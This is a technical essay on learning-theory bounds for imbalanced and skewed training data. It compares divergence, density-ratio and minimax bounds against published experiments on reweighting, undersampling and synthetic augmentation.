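All these cases become harder when the same input can come from either class. Cao and colleagues give an example with two classes that have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions of unit variance, centred at −1 and 1 on the first of two features. Class 1 makes up 90 per cent of the source and 10 per cent of the target. An input at 0 on that feature is equally typical of both classes, so it belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target. The labelling function therefore differs between source and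 target, even though each class has the same distribution in both.

The best source classifier predicts class 1 for everything above −1.10, and the best target classifier does so only above 1.10. The source classifier has 7 per cent error on the source and 49 per cent on the target. The class weights change by τ = 0.8 and $D$ is 0.68 for linear classifiers, so the divergence term is 0.55. λ is 0.32, because even the best single cut-off makes many errors where the classes overlap. The bound adds up to 0.93.

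Cao and colleagues offer the example to show that a source classifier can fail despite a low HΔH-divergence, but the divergence in their example is high. The earlier spam example is a better illustration because the inputs had the same distribution and only the correct cut-off moved.

### Who makes the argument

Published versions differ in which distributions they compare and how they measure the distance. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton (2021), in *Improving Fairness of AI Systems with Lossless De-biasing*, use the bound to justify adding synthetic examples of an underrepresented group. They compare a privileged group with an unprivileged one, and state that a classifier's errors on the two differ by at most $\tfrac12d_H+\lambda$ plus a sampling term. This bound combines the 2006 divergence with the corrected theorem's coefficient, and neither theorem supports it. If one group is the animals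 on their usual background and the other is the animals on an unusual one, $d_H$ and λ are both 0, yet the background rule classifies the whole first group correctly and the whole second group incorrectly.

Using the right divergence would not fully repair the argument. Synthetic examples change the training data but not the people the model will judge, so the real groups remain as far apart as before. The method also changes the distribution within a group. In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, Zhou and colleagues added favourable cases to the unprivileged group until their share rose from 51 to 61 per cent. They do report more equal outcomes, with their measure of disparity falling from 0.6 to 0.2 on a dataset about income, but the bound can't explain that result.

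The corrected divergence appears in Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*. They consider lenders, who learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. Their proof compares the biased data on one group with that group's true population, and adds half the HΔH-divergence between the two and a shared error. They argue that this penalty shrinks as the lender makes exploratory loans to applicants it would otherwise reject. However, the penalty measures a shift within a group, so it is 0 if each group's data are representative, however unequal the groups are in size.

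*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the numbered argument. It compares a skewed training set with a test set in which eight combinations of label and attributes are equally common. It starts from the total variation bound, which adds 0.375 for these proportions, then replaces it with a looser bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. This divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The order in the paper's formula gives 0.344, which adds 0.41 to the bound, but the paper reports 0.527, the value for the opposite order, which adds 0.51. Both orders give valid upper bounds.

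Li and colleagues put class skew into a term of its own. Their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\sum_i\bigl|\pi_i^S-\pi_i^T\bigr|+\sum_i\min(\pi_i^S,\pi_i^T)\,d_i+\lambda,$$

where $d_i$ is the divergence between source and target within class $i$. The separation is convenient, but the skew term is twice as large as it needs to be, because it counts the weight that some classes lose as well as the weight that others gain. For the microscopes with 28.9 and 81.2 per cent blastocysts, it is 1.046. The bound is therefore vacuous on their own example before anyone adds the other terms.

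Cao and colleagues try to include the change in $P(y\mid x)$ in their bound for imbalanced domains. They code labels and predictions as −1 and 1, and measure disagreements between functions of the form $y\,h(x)$ instead of $h(x)$. But for any example, $y\,h(x)$ differs from $y\,h'(x)$ exactly when $h(x)$ differs from $h'(x)$. The label cancels, so their term for the change in $P(y\mid x)$ is always 0. The divergence reduces to the usual one between the inputs, and any effect of the labels has to enter through λ.

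*Domain Adaptation via Rebalanced Sub-domain Alignment* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) matches each source group with the corresponding target group and weights each group's source error by that group's share of the target. It measures the distance between matched groups with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If each group has the same distribution in the source and the target, this distance is 0, and the skew appears only in the weights on the group errors.

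They also prove that, under certain conditions, their bound is at most slightly larger than the ordinary one. One condition is that weighting the groups by their target shares doesn't raise any classifier's source error. A classifier that does worse on the minority than on the majority violates this condition when the minority's share grows. So the comparison doesn't apply in the case people worry about with skewed data, though the bound itself doesn't require the condition.

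The table shows how much each formula adds for skew alone when the minority share rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the groups don't change, and $H$ can separate them perfectly.

| Work | Distributions compared | Measure of distance | Penalty for the skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | privileged and unprivileged group | half the H-divergence | does not depend on π |
| Yang and colleagues | biased and true data on one group | half the HΔH-divergence | 0 |
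| Alloula and colleagues | skewed training and uniform test | total variation, then Kullback–Leibler | 0.45, then 0.50 |
| Li and colleagues | source and target, class by class | change in class shares | 0.90 |
| Cao and colleagues | mixture of sources and target | HΔH-divergence without the factor 2 | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues | matching groups in source and target | Wasserstein-1 | 0, with reweighted source errors |

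### Adding balanced data

The bound suggests making the training distribution more like the test distribution. One way is to collect some balanced data. Ben-David and colleagues analyse this case in the journal version, for a learner that minimises a weighted error

$$\varepsilon_\alpha(h)=\alpha\,\varepsilon_T(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_S(h).$$

This differs from the target error by exactly $(1-\alpha)$ times the difference between source and target error. Their Lemma 4 follows directly:

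$$|\varepsilon_\alpha(h)-\varepsilon_T(h)|\le(1-\alpha)\Bigl(\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda\Bigr).$$

Giving the balanced data a weight of $\alpha$ multiplies the whole penalty by $1-\alpha$, because the blend of balanced and skewed data has a minority share of $\alpha/2+(1-\alpha)\pi$, which is $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12-\pi)$ below one half.

For the photographs, a weight of one half reduces the penalty from 0.45 to 0.225. The bound for the background rule stays at 0.5, however, because the rule's weighted error is now 0.275, and 0.275 + 0.225 = 0.5. The weighting helps by raising the rule's error in training from 5 per cent to 27.5 per cent, which makes the rule a much weaker candidate when the learner selects a hypothesis.

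If every example has equal weight, α is the fraction of the data that comes from the balanced set. A developer who starts with 9,500 majority and 500 minority examples can raise the minority share to 25 per cent by adding either 8,000 balanced examples or about 2,670 minority examples.

More weight on a small balanced sample also means more sampling error. Let β be the fraction of the $m$ labelled examples that come from the target, $\hat h$ the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error on the sample, and $h_T$ the best hypothesis for the target. If we know the divergence exactly, Theorem 3 of Ben-David and colleagues says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

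$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h)\le\varepsilon_T(h_T)+4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2(m+1))+2\log(8/\delta)}{m}}+2(1-\alpha)\Bigl(\tfrac12d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda\Bigr).$$

The penalty has a factor of 2 because the proof uses Lemma 4 twice, once for $\hat h$ and once for $h_T$.

Suppose a learner chooses among thresholds using 10,000 skewed examples and 1,000 balanced ones, with a divergence term of 0.45, λ = 0 and 95 per cent confidence. The theorem's bound on excess error over $h_T$ is 1.03 if all examples count equally, 0.81 if α is one half, and 0.69 if the learner ignores the skewed data. None of these is a useful guarantee, but the bound is lowest when the learner discards the skewed examples, which are ten elevenths of the data. Under the simpler formula used for the product reviews, discarding them gives the lowest bound above about 5 balanced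 examples per unit of VC dimension with a penalty of 0.45, and above about 123 with a penalty of 0.09.

This advice comes from treating the skewed data as a single source whose composition the learner can't change. If the examples have group labels, the learner can do better.

### Rebalancing the data already there

With group labels, the learner can give minority examples more weight. Jamal and colleagues derive the weights from importance sampling, which multiplies each example's loss by its density ratio (target over source probability). If the groups don't change between source and target, this ratio depends only on the group. At a minority share of 5 per cent, each minority example gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each majority example 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. The expected weighted error then equals the balanced error.

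The journal version by Ben-David and colleagues also covers this case, because it allows several sources and we can treat each group as one. Theorem 4 uses the weighted average of the divergences between each source and the target. Both groups are equally far from the half-and-half test, so this average is the same for any weights, and the theorem gives no reason to rebalance. Theorem 5 uses the divergence between the weighted mixture of the sources and the target. If the minority has weight $w \le \tfrac12$, this divergence is $(\tfrac12-w)D$, which is zero when the two groups have equal weight.

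The price is again sampling error, which grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{w^2}{\pi}+\frac{(1-w)^2}{1-\pi}}.$$

The table gives this factor for 10,000 training examples with a minority share of 5 per cent, together with the number of equally weighted examples that would have the same sampling error.

| Weight on the minority | Divergence term for $D=1$ | Sampling error multiplied by | Equivalent number of examples |
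|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 5,400 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2.29 | 1,900 |

Full rebalancing leaves the equivalent of $4\pi(1-\pi)m$ examples. That is 1,900 here, but a minority share of 1 per cent would leave fewer than 400. Partial rebalancing can be the better choice when the hypotheses in $H$ separate the groups poorly, because there is then little divergence to remove.

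The weights also have to be assigned to the right groups. In the photographs, giving cows and camels equal weight changes nothing, because each already makes up half of the training set, and the same is true of grass and sand. Only weighting the combinations of animal and background reduces the divergence. For this kind of skew, *Bias In, Bias Out?* weights the examples that follow the spurious correlation and those that go against it in inverse proportion to each group's frequency.

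The divergence is symmetric, so the bound does not inherently favour balanced data. A model trained on half-and-half data has the same penalty of 0.45 when 95 per cent of its users belong to the majority. Rebalancing helps with a balanced test but may hurt elsewhere. In simulations, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that a widely used reweighting method shifts errors onto some groups, especially small groups in which the predicted condition is more common. Overall accuracy did not reveal this shift.

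## Why a weaker guarantee is not a higher error

The skewed-data argument gives an upper bound on balanced-test error that rises as the minority share π falls. The bound does not imply that skewed data limit how accurate a model can be on that test.

If a classifier gets 3 per cent of each group wrong, its error is 3 per cent for any mixture of the two groups, so its training and test errors are equal. But with $D=1$ and λ = 0, the bound on its test error is 0.03 for balanced training data, 0.48 for π = 0.05 and 0.52 for π = 0.01. If it did better on the minority than on the majority, its balanced error would be lower than its training error.

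To show that skewed data limit accuracy, we need a lower bound, a level of error that no learning algorithm can avoid. Such bounds exist, but they depend on different quantities from those in the divergence bound.

### The density-ratio bound

Even as an upper bound, the divergence bound is often far from the best available. Mistakes on the minority contribute $\pi\,e_{\text{min}}(h)$ to the training error, so $e_{\text{min}}(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)/\pi$. Putting this into the exact formula for the gap between test and training error gives

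$$\varepsilon_T(h)=\varepsilon_S(h)+\bigl(\tfrac12-\pi\bigr)\bigl(e_{\text{min}}(h)-e_{\text{maj}}(h)\bigr)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\bigl(\tfrac12-\pi\bigr)\frac{\varepsilon_S(h)}{\pi}=\frac{\varepsilon_S(h)}{2\pi}.$$

With a training error of 0.01 and π = 0.05, the balanced error is at most 0.10. A classifier reaches exactly 0.10 if it gets 20 per cent of the minority wrong and none of the majority. The divergence bound with $D=1$ and λ = 0 is 0.46, far above the balanced error of any classifier with this training error.

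Hsu shows in *Balanced error rate* (2023) that the factor $1/(2\pi)$ is the density ratio of a minority example, and therefore its weight in rebalancing. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) gives a more general version of the bound. If the labels agree and no event is more than $w$ times as probable in the target as in the source, the target error is at most $w$ times the source error.

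The density-ratio bound has no λ because the distribution of inputs and labels within each group is the same in training and testing. In the blood-test example, where the groups need different diagnoses for the same readings, the majority's rule has a training error of 0.01. The density-ratio bound on its balanced error is 0.10, which equals the actual error, while the standard divergence bound is 0.12. In general, unlabelled data can't confirm that two domains label inputs the same way, which is why Ben-David and colleagues could construct cases where reweighting ruins a good classifier.

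With λ = 0, the density-ratio bound is tighter than the divergence bound whenever $\varepsilon_S(h)<\pi D$. The divergence bound allows the minority error to exceed the majority error by $D$, however low the training error is. But if the training error is below $\pi D$, the minority error must be below $D$. The table gives both bounds for a training error of 0.01.

| Minority share π | Divergence bound, $D=1$ | Divergence bound, $D=0.2$ | Density-ratio bound |
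|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The divergence bound is useful when the hypotheses in $H$ do not separate the groups well and the minority is very small. When $D=1$, it is smaller than the other bound only if the training error exceeds π, and both bounds are then above one half.

Density ratios are often hard to use because they can be unbounded. For example, the ratio between two bell curves with the same width and different centres has no maximum. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing theory assumes either that the ratio is bounded or that the learner knows it exactly. Mixtures of fixed groups meet both conditions if every test group occurs in training and the developer knows each group's share.

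For other shifts, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, replace the largest ratio with a kind of average. One version of their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\sqrt{d_2\,\varepsilon_S(h)},$$

where $d_2$ is the average density ratio under the target distribution. In the running case $d_2$ is 5.26 if we count the group as part of each example, so the bound is 0.23. That is worse than 0.10, but the formula can still work when the largest ratio is infinite. They also prove that their bounds are almost tight, by taking any classifier and building a target distribution that gives more weight to the inputs it gets wrong.

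### Few minority examples make the training error uncertain

Both bounds use the true training error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, which the developer can only estimate. The density-ratio bound multiplies any uncertainty in that estimate by $1/(2\pi)$. Suppose a learner chooses a threshold with an empirical error of 0.01 on 10,000 examples. The general VC guarantee adds 0.078, so the true training error is at most 0.088. The density-ratio bound is 0.88 and the divergence bound is 0.54. The divergence bound is now smaller, but neither is useful.

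Held-out data give a much better estimate because the classifier is fixed before anyone looks at them. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, studies the estimate of the target error that weights each mistake by its density ratio. For 10,000 held-out examples from the running case, the paper's simplest bound on the sampling error uses only the largest weight, here 10, and gives 13.6 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A sharper one-sided bound uses the average squared weight, again 5.26, and gives 5.8 points. That average is also why 10,000 skewed examples had the same sampling error as about 1,900 equally weighted ones.

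Error estimates from smaller samples are much less certain. If a classifier's minority error is 10 per cent and the held-out data contain 50 minority examples, it will usually make between 1 and 9 mistakes on them. The developer could therefore estimate the minority error as anything from 2 to 18 per cent.

Weighting can fail badly when the ratios vary more widely. Cortes and colleagues describe bell-shaped training and test distributions with the same centre, where the test distribution is ten times as wide. A few extreme training points get such large weights that they determine which hypothesis the learner chooses. In a related experiment with mixtures of bell curves, when the training distribution was 0.3 times as wide as the test distribution, the error stayed close to 50 per cent even with 5,000 training points. When it was 0.75 times as wide, learning succeeded fairly quickly.

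### A lower bound in the number of minority examples

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) proves a real limit for learning from skewed training data when the test is balanced. The learner has $n_{\text{maj}}$ majority and $n_{\text{min}}$ minority examples and knows which are which. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1. When the groups are the two classes, the only other assumption is that the density of each class has a slope of at most 1.

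Their result concerns excess error, which is the error of the learned classifier minus that of the best possible one. For every learning algorithm, there is a problem of this kind on which the expected excess error is at least

$$\frac{1}{600}\,n_{\text{min}}^{-1/3}.$$

The number of majority examples doesn't appear. Unlimited majority data would determine the majority density exactly, but classifying an input also requires knowing whether the minority density there is higher or lower.

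A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the majority density is flat, and divide the interval into $K$ bins. In each bin, the minority density is slightly above the majority density on one half and slightly below it on the other, and the learner has to find out which half has the higher minority density. Because the densities change gradually, the difference can only be of order $1/K$. Detecting it takes about $K^2$ minority examples per bin, or $K^3$ in total. With fewer, the learner is practically guessing in every bin. Each wrong guess adds an error of order $1/K^2$, so the total over $K$ bins is of order $1/K$. Setting $K=n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$ gives the stated rate.

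The constant makes the limit tiny, at 0.02 percentage points with 500 minority examples. The limit is useful for its rate. In the worst case, halving the excess error takes eight times as many minority examples, and extra majority examples don't help.

Chatterji and colleagues also prove an upper bound for undersampling, which discards majority examples at random until the groups are equal in size. Their classifier then divides the interval into about $n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$ bins and predicts the more common label in each. Its excess error is at most a constant times $n_{\text{min}}^{-1/3}$. This matches the lower bound, so no method that keeps all the data can improve on this rate for every problem in the class.

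A learner can throw away 9,000 of 10,000 examples and lose little because most of the uncertainty comes from the minority class. For estimating a fixed classifier's balanced error, 500 minority and 9,500 majority examples give the same precision as 1,900 balanced ones, and undersampling leaves 1,000. Even an infinite supply of majority examples would only raise the 1,900 to 2,000.

The divergence term depends on the minority share π, whereas the minimax lower bound depends on the number of minority examples. If a developer with 500 examples of each class adds 9,000 majority examples, π falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The divergence term rises from 0 to 0.45 for $D=1$, but the lower bound stays the same because a learner can discard the added examples. If the developer instead keeps π at 0.05 and collects a thousand times as much data, the divergence term stays at 0.45 while the lower bound falls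 to a tenth of its previous value.

Majority examples are more useful when the groups differ in their inputs but share a labelling rule. For this case, Chatterji and colleagues define the overlap $o$ as 1 minus the total variation distance between the groups' inputs, and assume that the probability of each label changes gradually with the input. The lower bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{200}\bigl((2-o)\,n_{\text{min}}+o\,n_{\text{maj}}\bigr)^{-1/3}.$$

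With 500 minority and 9,500 majority examples, the quantity in the large brackets is 1,000 when the groups do not overlap, 5,500 when the overlap is one half, and 10,000 when the groups are identical. Undersampling may therefore waste useful data when the overlap is large. The published comparison of methods may include an example. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, undersampling had a worst-group accuracy of 68.9 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for the best method. On four of the other five datasets, undersampling was at most about 3 points behind.

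To see whether neural networks behave similarly, Chatterji and colleagues started with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs from CIFAR-10, and tested on 1,000 of each. They weighted the rarer class more heavily during training. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats did little and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original 5 to 1 ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs. Results from one pair of classes can't confirm the exponent, but they support the claim that the number of minority examples is what limits accuracy.

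### Margins that depend on class size

Upper bounds can also use the number of examples in each class. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, consider networks that classify all their training data correctly. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and $\gamma_j$ is the smallest margin among the $n_j$ training examples of class $j$. For two classes, leaving out smaller terms, their bound on the balanced error is proportional to

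$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}.$$

Moving the decision boundary towards one class reduces that class's margin and increases the other's by the same amount, so the sum of the margins is fixed. The bound is lowest when each class's margin is proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$, where $n_j$ is the number of training examples in class $j$. With 500 and 9,500 examples, the rare class should have a margin about 2.1 times as large as the common one, which lowers the bound by 11 per cent compared with equal margins.

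They built a training loss on this rule and report better results on several image datasets. But the formula is an upper bound, and they acknowledge that it may not be tight. If the error falls faster with sample size than the bound implies, the best exponent would be −1/3 instead of −1/4.

### Learning for the wrong mixture

Skew can raise the balanced error even when the learner has unlimited data, as in the earlier example of two overlapping bell-shaped classes with centres 2 apart. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, give a formula for how much of the rare class the resulting classifier misses. If that class makes up 5 per cent of the training data, the best classifier for the training distribution misses 68 per cent of it and has a balanced error of 34 per cent, while both figures are 16 per cent for the best classifier for balanced data.

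More skewed data would not close this gap, but changing the objective would. A learner could, for example, estimate the probability $g(x)$ that an input belongs to the rare class in the training distribution, and convert it to the balanced probability

$$\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_0+\pi_1\bigl(1/g(x)-1\bigr)},$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the training shares of the common and rare class. At a rare share of 5 per cent, an estimate of 0.05 becomes 0.5. The correction is cheap, but it magnifies mistakes in $g$. The guarantee that Xia and Klusowski prove for it has an error larger by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{\pi_1}$, or 4.5 here, than their guarantee for rebalanced training data.

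Rebalancing here means adding artificial examples of the rare class. Xia and Klusowski bound the excess loss by two terms: the excess loss from training on truly balanced data, and a transfer error that depends on how well the artificial examples match the real distribution of the rare class. The simplest method, bootstrapping, repeats existing rare examples at random. With $N_1$ real rare examples, its guarantee matches that for $2N_1$ balanced examples, up to logarithmic factors. Undersampling has nearly the same guarantee. As in the minimax result, the number of rare examples determines the effective sample size.

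A popular alternative, SMOTE, places new examples on straight lines between neighbouring rare ones. Its guarantee has an additional term of order $N_1^{-1/d}$, where $N_1$ is the number of rare examples and $d$ is the number of features. With 500 rare examples and 15 features, this is 0.66, so the term has barely shrunk.

This again compares only upper bounds, but Xia and Klusowski also ran simulations with logistic regression and a rare class of 10 per cent. SMOTE had a higher excess loss than bootstrapping in nearly all of them, and the gap grew with the number of features.

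### Synthetic data for groups

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, study groups and classes together. They measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' true positive rates, the shares of actual positives that the classifier finds. The classifier isn't given the group an input belongs to.

One of their theorems gives a lower bound on this difference for the best classifier on the training distribution. If the majority is the favoured group, the difference is at least a constant times $\tfrac12-\pi$, even though each group's distribution stays the same. The same factor appears in the divergence bound, but in this theorem it describes harm that must occur.

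The theorem needs stronger conditions, however. Near the decision boundary, a member of the minority must be more likely to be positive than a member of the majority with the same features. As the minority share falls, the classifier then stops predicting "positive" for some of these inputs, and the minority loses a larger fraction of its true positives than the majority does. If both groups have the same labelling rule, this condition fails and the theorem gives no lower bound. The theorem therefore supports the skewed-data argument best when no single rule suits both groups, but step 4 of that argument assumes that λ is small, which means that one rule does suit both.

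Ma and colleagues also analyse full balancing, which adds synthetic examples until every combination of group and class is equally common. With unlimited data and under certain conditions, the balanced error is then at most $2\epsilon$ above the best possible, where $\epsilon$ averages the generator's errors according to how much synthetic data each combination needs. In the cow and camel photographs, with background as the group, if the total variation distance between the generated and real distributions is 0.1 for each of the two rare combinations, $\epsilon$ is about 0.047 and the bound on excess error is 9.5 percentage points. The generator also has to learn from the few minority examples available, unless it draws on knowledge from elsewhere.

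Exact balance is not always the best choice. It makes the combinations equal in size but does not equalise their distributions, so the groups' true positive rates can still differ. Ma and colleagues propose using cross-validation to choose how much synthetic data to use for each combination, with a limit on how much accuracy can be lost.

Their simulations separate two kinds of skew. In the first, they cut the minority group from 3,000 to 60 of the 6,000 training examples and kept half of each group positive. The difference in true positive rates between the groups generally grew, but accuracy on a balanced test stayed comparatively stable, even though the factor in the divergence term rises from 0 to 0.49 over this range. Accuracy on the balanced test fell when they instead made positives rare within one group.

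### The worst-case argument for uniform data

Another argument for balanced training data doesn't assume a particular test distribution. In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) study a classifier's worst-case error across all sufficiently varied test distributions. They measure variety by entropy, which is highest for the uniform distribution. They prove that if a learner can reach the same error on any training distribution, uniform training data give the lowest worst-case error.

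A classifier with a training error of 1 per cent might get every example wrong in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the training data. Its error would then be higher on a test with more of that group. If all groups are equally common in training, a classifier with the same 1 per cent error can't get a whole group wrong unless there are at least 100 groups.

The theorem assumes that the classifiers being compared have equal training errors, as does step 5 of the skewed-data argument. But balancing the data usually changes the training error, as it does for the background rule. Loukas and colleagues also point out that their theorem does not account for sampling error or any preference the learning algorithm has for some classifiers over others.

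Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, analyse a network with one hidden layer, trained on groups that share a labelling rule and have bell-shaped input distributions. If the groups' centres are equally far from zero, the guarantees improve when the group with the least spread makes up more of the training data, and worsen when the group with the most spread does, even for that group itself. These guarantees are also upper bounds, but they show that a larger minority share does not always improve a theoretical guarantee.

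### When discarding majority data helps

Undersampling sometimes does better than training on all the data, and the usual upper bounds can't explain this. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) points out that these bounds limit the error of the worst classifier that fits the training data. Discarding examples lets more classifiers fit, so the error of the worst one can't fall.

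Their explanation depends on which of these classifiers the algorithm picks. They study the maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. With one feature, the boundary lies halfway between the two closest examples from opposite classes.

Suppose both classes have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Among 9,500 majority examples, the most extreme is typically about 3.7 from the centre, but among 500 minority examples it is about 2.9. The boundary therefore moves about 0.4 towards the minority. If each centre is 3.7 from the midpoint between them, this raises the minority error from roughly 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 2,000. Undersampling makes the extremes similar and brings the boundary back to the middle.

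If the classes have uniform distributions, the most extreme majority example is already close to the edge, so extra examples hardly change it and undersampling brings no benefit. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for groups with a spurious correlation, where the long tails of the majority groups tilt the boundary and make the classifier rely on the spurious feature. In the Waterbirds data, the main features have tails that don't look uniform, and the researchers suggest that this may be partly why undersampling works there.

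Giving the minority more weight would not help in this setting. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the nearest examples are, so reweighting the examples does not move it, although removing some of them can.

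## Measured performance on balanced tests

Networks trained on skewed data usually lose accuracy on a balanced test, but the loss can be almost three times as large on one task as on another with the same skew. The minority share π therefore cannot explain the difference. Several recent experiments in which researchers controlled the group proportions help to explain it.

### One skew, four datasets

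Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with the same skew for their 2025 study of bias mitigation. Every example has a label $Y$ and two attributes, $A$ and $S$, each with two values.

| Data | Label $Y$ | Attribute $A$ | Attribute $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | even or odd | background colour | colour of the digit |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex |
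| Civil Comments, online comments | toxic or not | mentions gender | mentions religion |
| CelebA faces | blonde hair | perceived gender | smiling |

In the training data, $A$ is correlated with the label $Y$. For example, even digits mostly have one background colour and odd digits the other. This pattern holds for 95 per cent of the examples with one value of $S$ and 80 per cent of those with the other, or 87.5 per cent overall. In the test data, all eight combinations of $Y$, $A$ and $S$ are equally common, so $A$ is unrelated to the label.

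The design imitates a real problem. A diagnostic model for chest X-rays worked better for one sex than for the other, and balancing the sexes in its training data did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that the proportion of patients with them differed between men and women.

Examples that follow the pattern make up 87.5 per cent of the training distribution and 50 per cent of the test distribution, so the total variation distance between the two sets of proportions is 0.375. Because the labelling rule doesn't change, the test error is at most the error on the skewed distribution plus 0.375, by the sharper form of the total variation theorem. The table compares this bound with the results of ordinary training, using validation data with the same skew to estimate the first term. All figures are percentages.

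| Data | Accuracy on skewed validation data | Accuracy on balanced test | Test error | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.3 | 69.8 | 30.2 | 43.2 |
| CheXpert | 89.8 | 65.9 | 34.1 | 47.7 |
| Civil Comments | 88.6 | 72.6 | 27.4 | 48.9 |
| CelebA | 95.4 | 86.5 | 13.5 | 42.1 |

These drops are changes in accuracy, although the paper's text describes them as changes in AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The table they come from has accuracy as its heading, and averaging its accuracies for the two values of $S$ gives almost exactly the overall figures. The test AUCs, given in an appendix, are different: 0.79, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.94 in the order of the table.

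The bound holds for all four datasets, but it is well above the measured errors and just below the 50 per cent error that guessing would give. Accuracy fell by between 9 and 25 percentage points, and the bound allows a fall of 37.5. A classifier that used only $A$ would reach that limit, with an error of 12.5 per cent on the skewed data and 50 per cent on the test.

The networks differ in how much they rely on $A$, and the bound has no term for this difference. We can estimate it from the exact formula for the gap between test and training error, if we assume that $S$ doesn't affect the errors. On examples that break the pattern, the X-ray model is wrong about 66 per cent of the time and the CelebA model about 25 per cent. On examples that follow it, both are wrong about 2 per cent of the time. Perhaps the CelebA model relies less on the shortcut because blonde hair is easier to learn than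 fluid around the lungs.

Alloula and colleagues also repeated the MNIST experiment with a weaker pattern, which held for 77.5 per cent of the training examples. This reduced the divergence term from 0.375 to 0.275, and the test results improved, as expected.

### Rebalancing the right groups

Alloula and colleagues then tried to recover the lost performance. They used two reweighting methods: resampling, which draws every group equally often, and group DRO, which puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss. For each method, they compared 15 ways of dividing the training data into groups. Some used $A$, $Y$ or $S$ alone, and others used combinations of them, random groups, or groups with up to half of the group labels wrong. They also tested two methods that change the network itself, with 12 groupings each, and report training 306 models in total.

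Some groupings raised the test AUC by more than 0.07, and others lowered it by up to 0.08. With the reweighting methods, the groupings that helped were ones that separate the combinations of $A$ and $Y$. Resampling by $Y$, $A$, $S$ or the combinations of $S$ and $Y$ leaves the training distribution unchanged, because each of these already divides the data into groups of equal size, as with the cows and camels.

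To put numbers on this, the paper gives the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the balanced distribution that each grouping can reach.

| Groups given equal weight | Published divergence | Divergence in the order of the paper's formula | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$, $A$, $S$, or $S$ with $Y$ | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.375 |
| $A$ with $Y$ | 0.113 | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| all eight combinations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

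The two divergence columns differ only in the order of the distributions. Weighting the combinations of $A$ and $Y$ equally leaves some divergence because 80 per cent of the examples that break the pattern have the same value of $S$. If $S$ is unrelated to the label, the remaining divergence should do little harm.

Across the 15 groupings, the correlation between the smallest achievable divergence and the test AUC had an absolute value between 0.73 and 0.97, depending on the dataset and method. This strong correlation mostly reflects the difference between two clusters, since six groupings have a divergence of 0.527, eight have one between 0.113 and 0.189, and one has 0. It is therefore good evidence that a grouping has to separate the examples that break the pattern from those that follow it, but much weaker evidence that a slightly smaller divergence gives a slightly better model.

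A correlation also can't test the bound. Multiplying every divergence by ten, or by a tenth, would make the bound looser or false but leave the correlation unchanged. Swapping the order of the distributions when computing the divergence would hardly change the correlation either. The correlation shows only that the divergence was a useful guide to which grouping to choose. Other quantities, such as the total weight on examples that break the pattern, rise and fall with the divergence and might predict the results equally well.

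Two results don't fit the divergence account. Grouping by $S$ lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments, even though resampling by $S$ doesn't change the training distribution. Alloula and colleagues suspect that the mitigation methods are worse than ordinary training when there is nothing to correct. Balancing all eight combinations reduced the divergence to zero but recovered only part of the loss. Balanced accuracy then averaged about 80 per cent across the four datasets and both methods, compared with 74 per cent for ordinary training. The ordinary models had reached 92 per cent on the skewed validation data.

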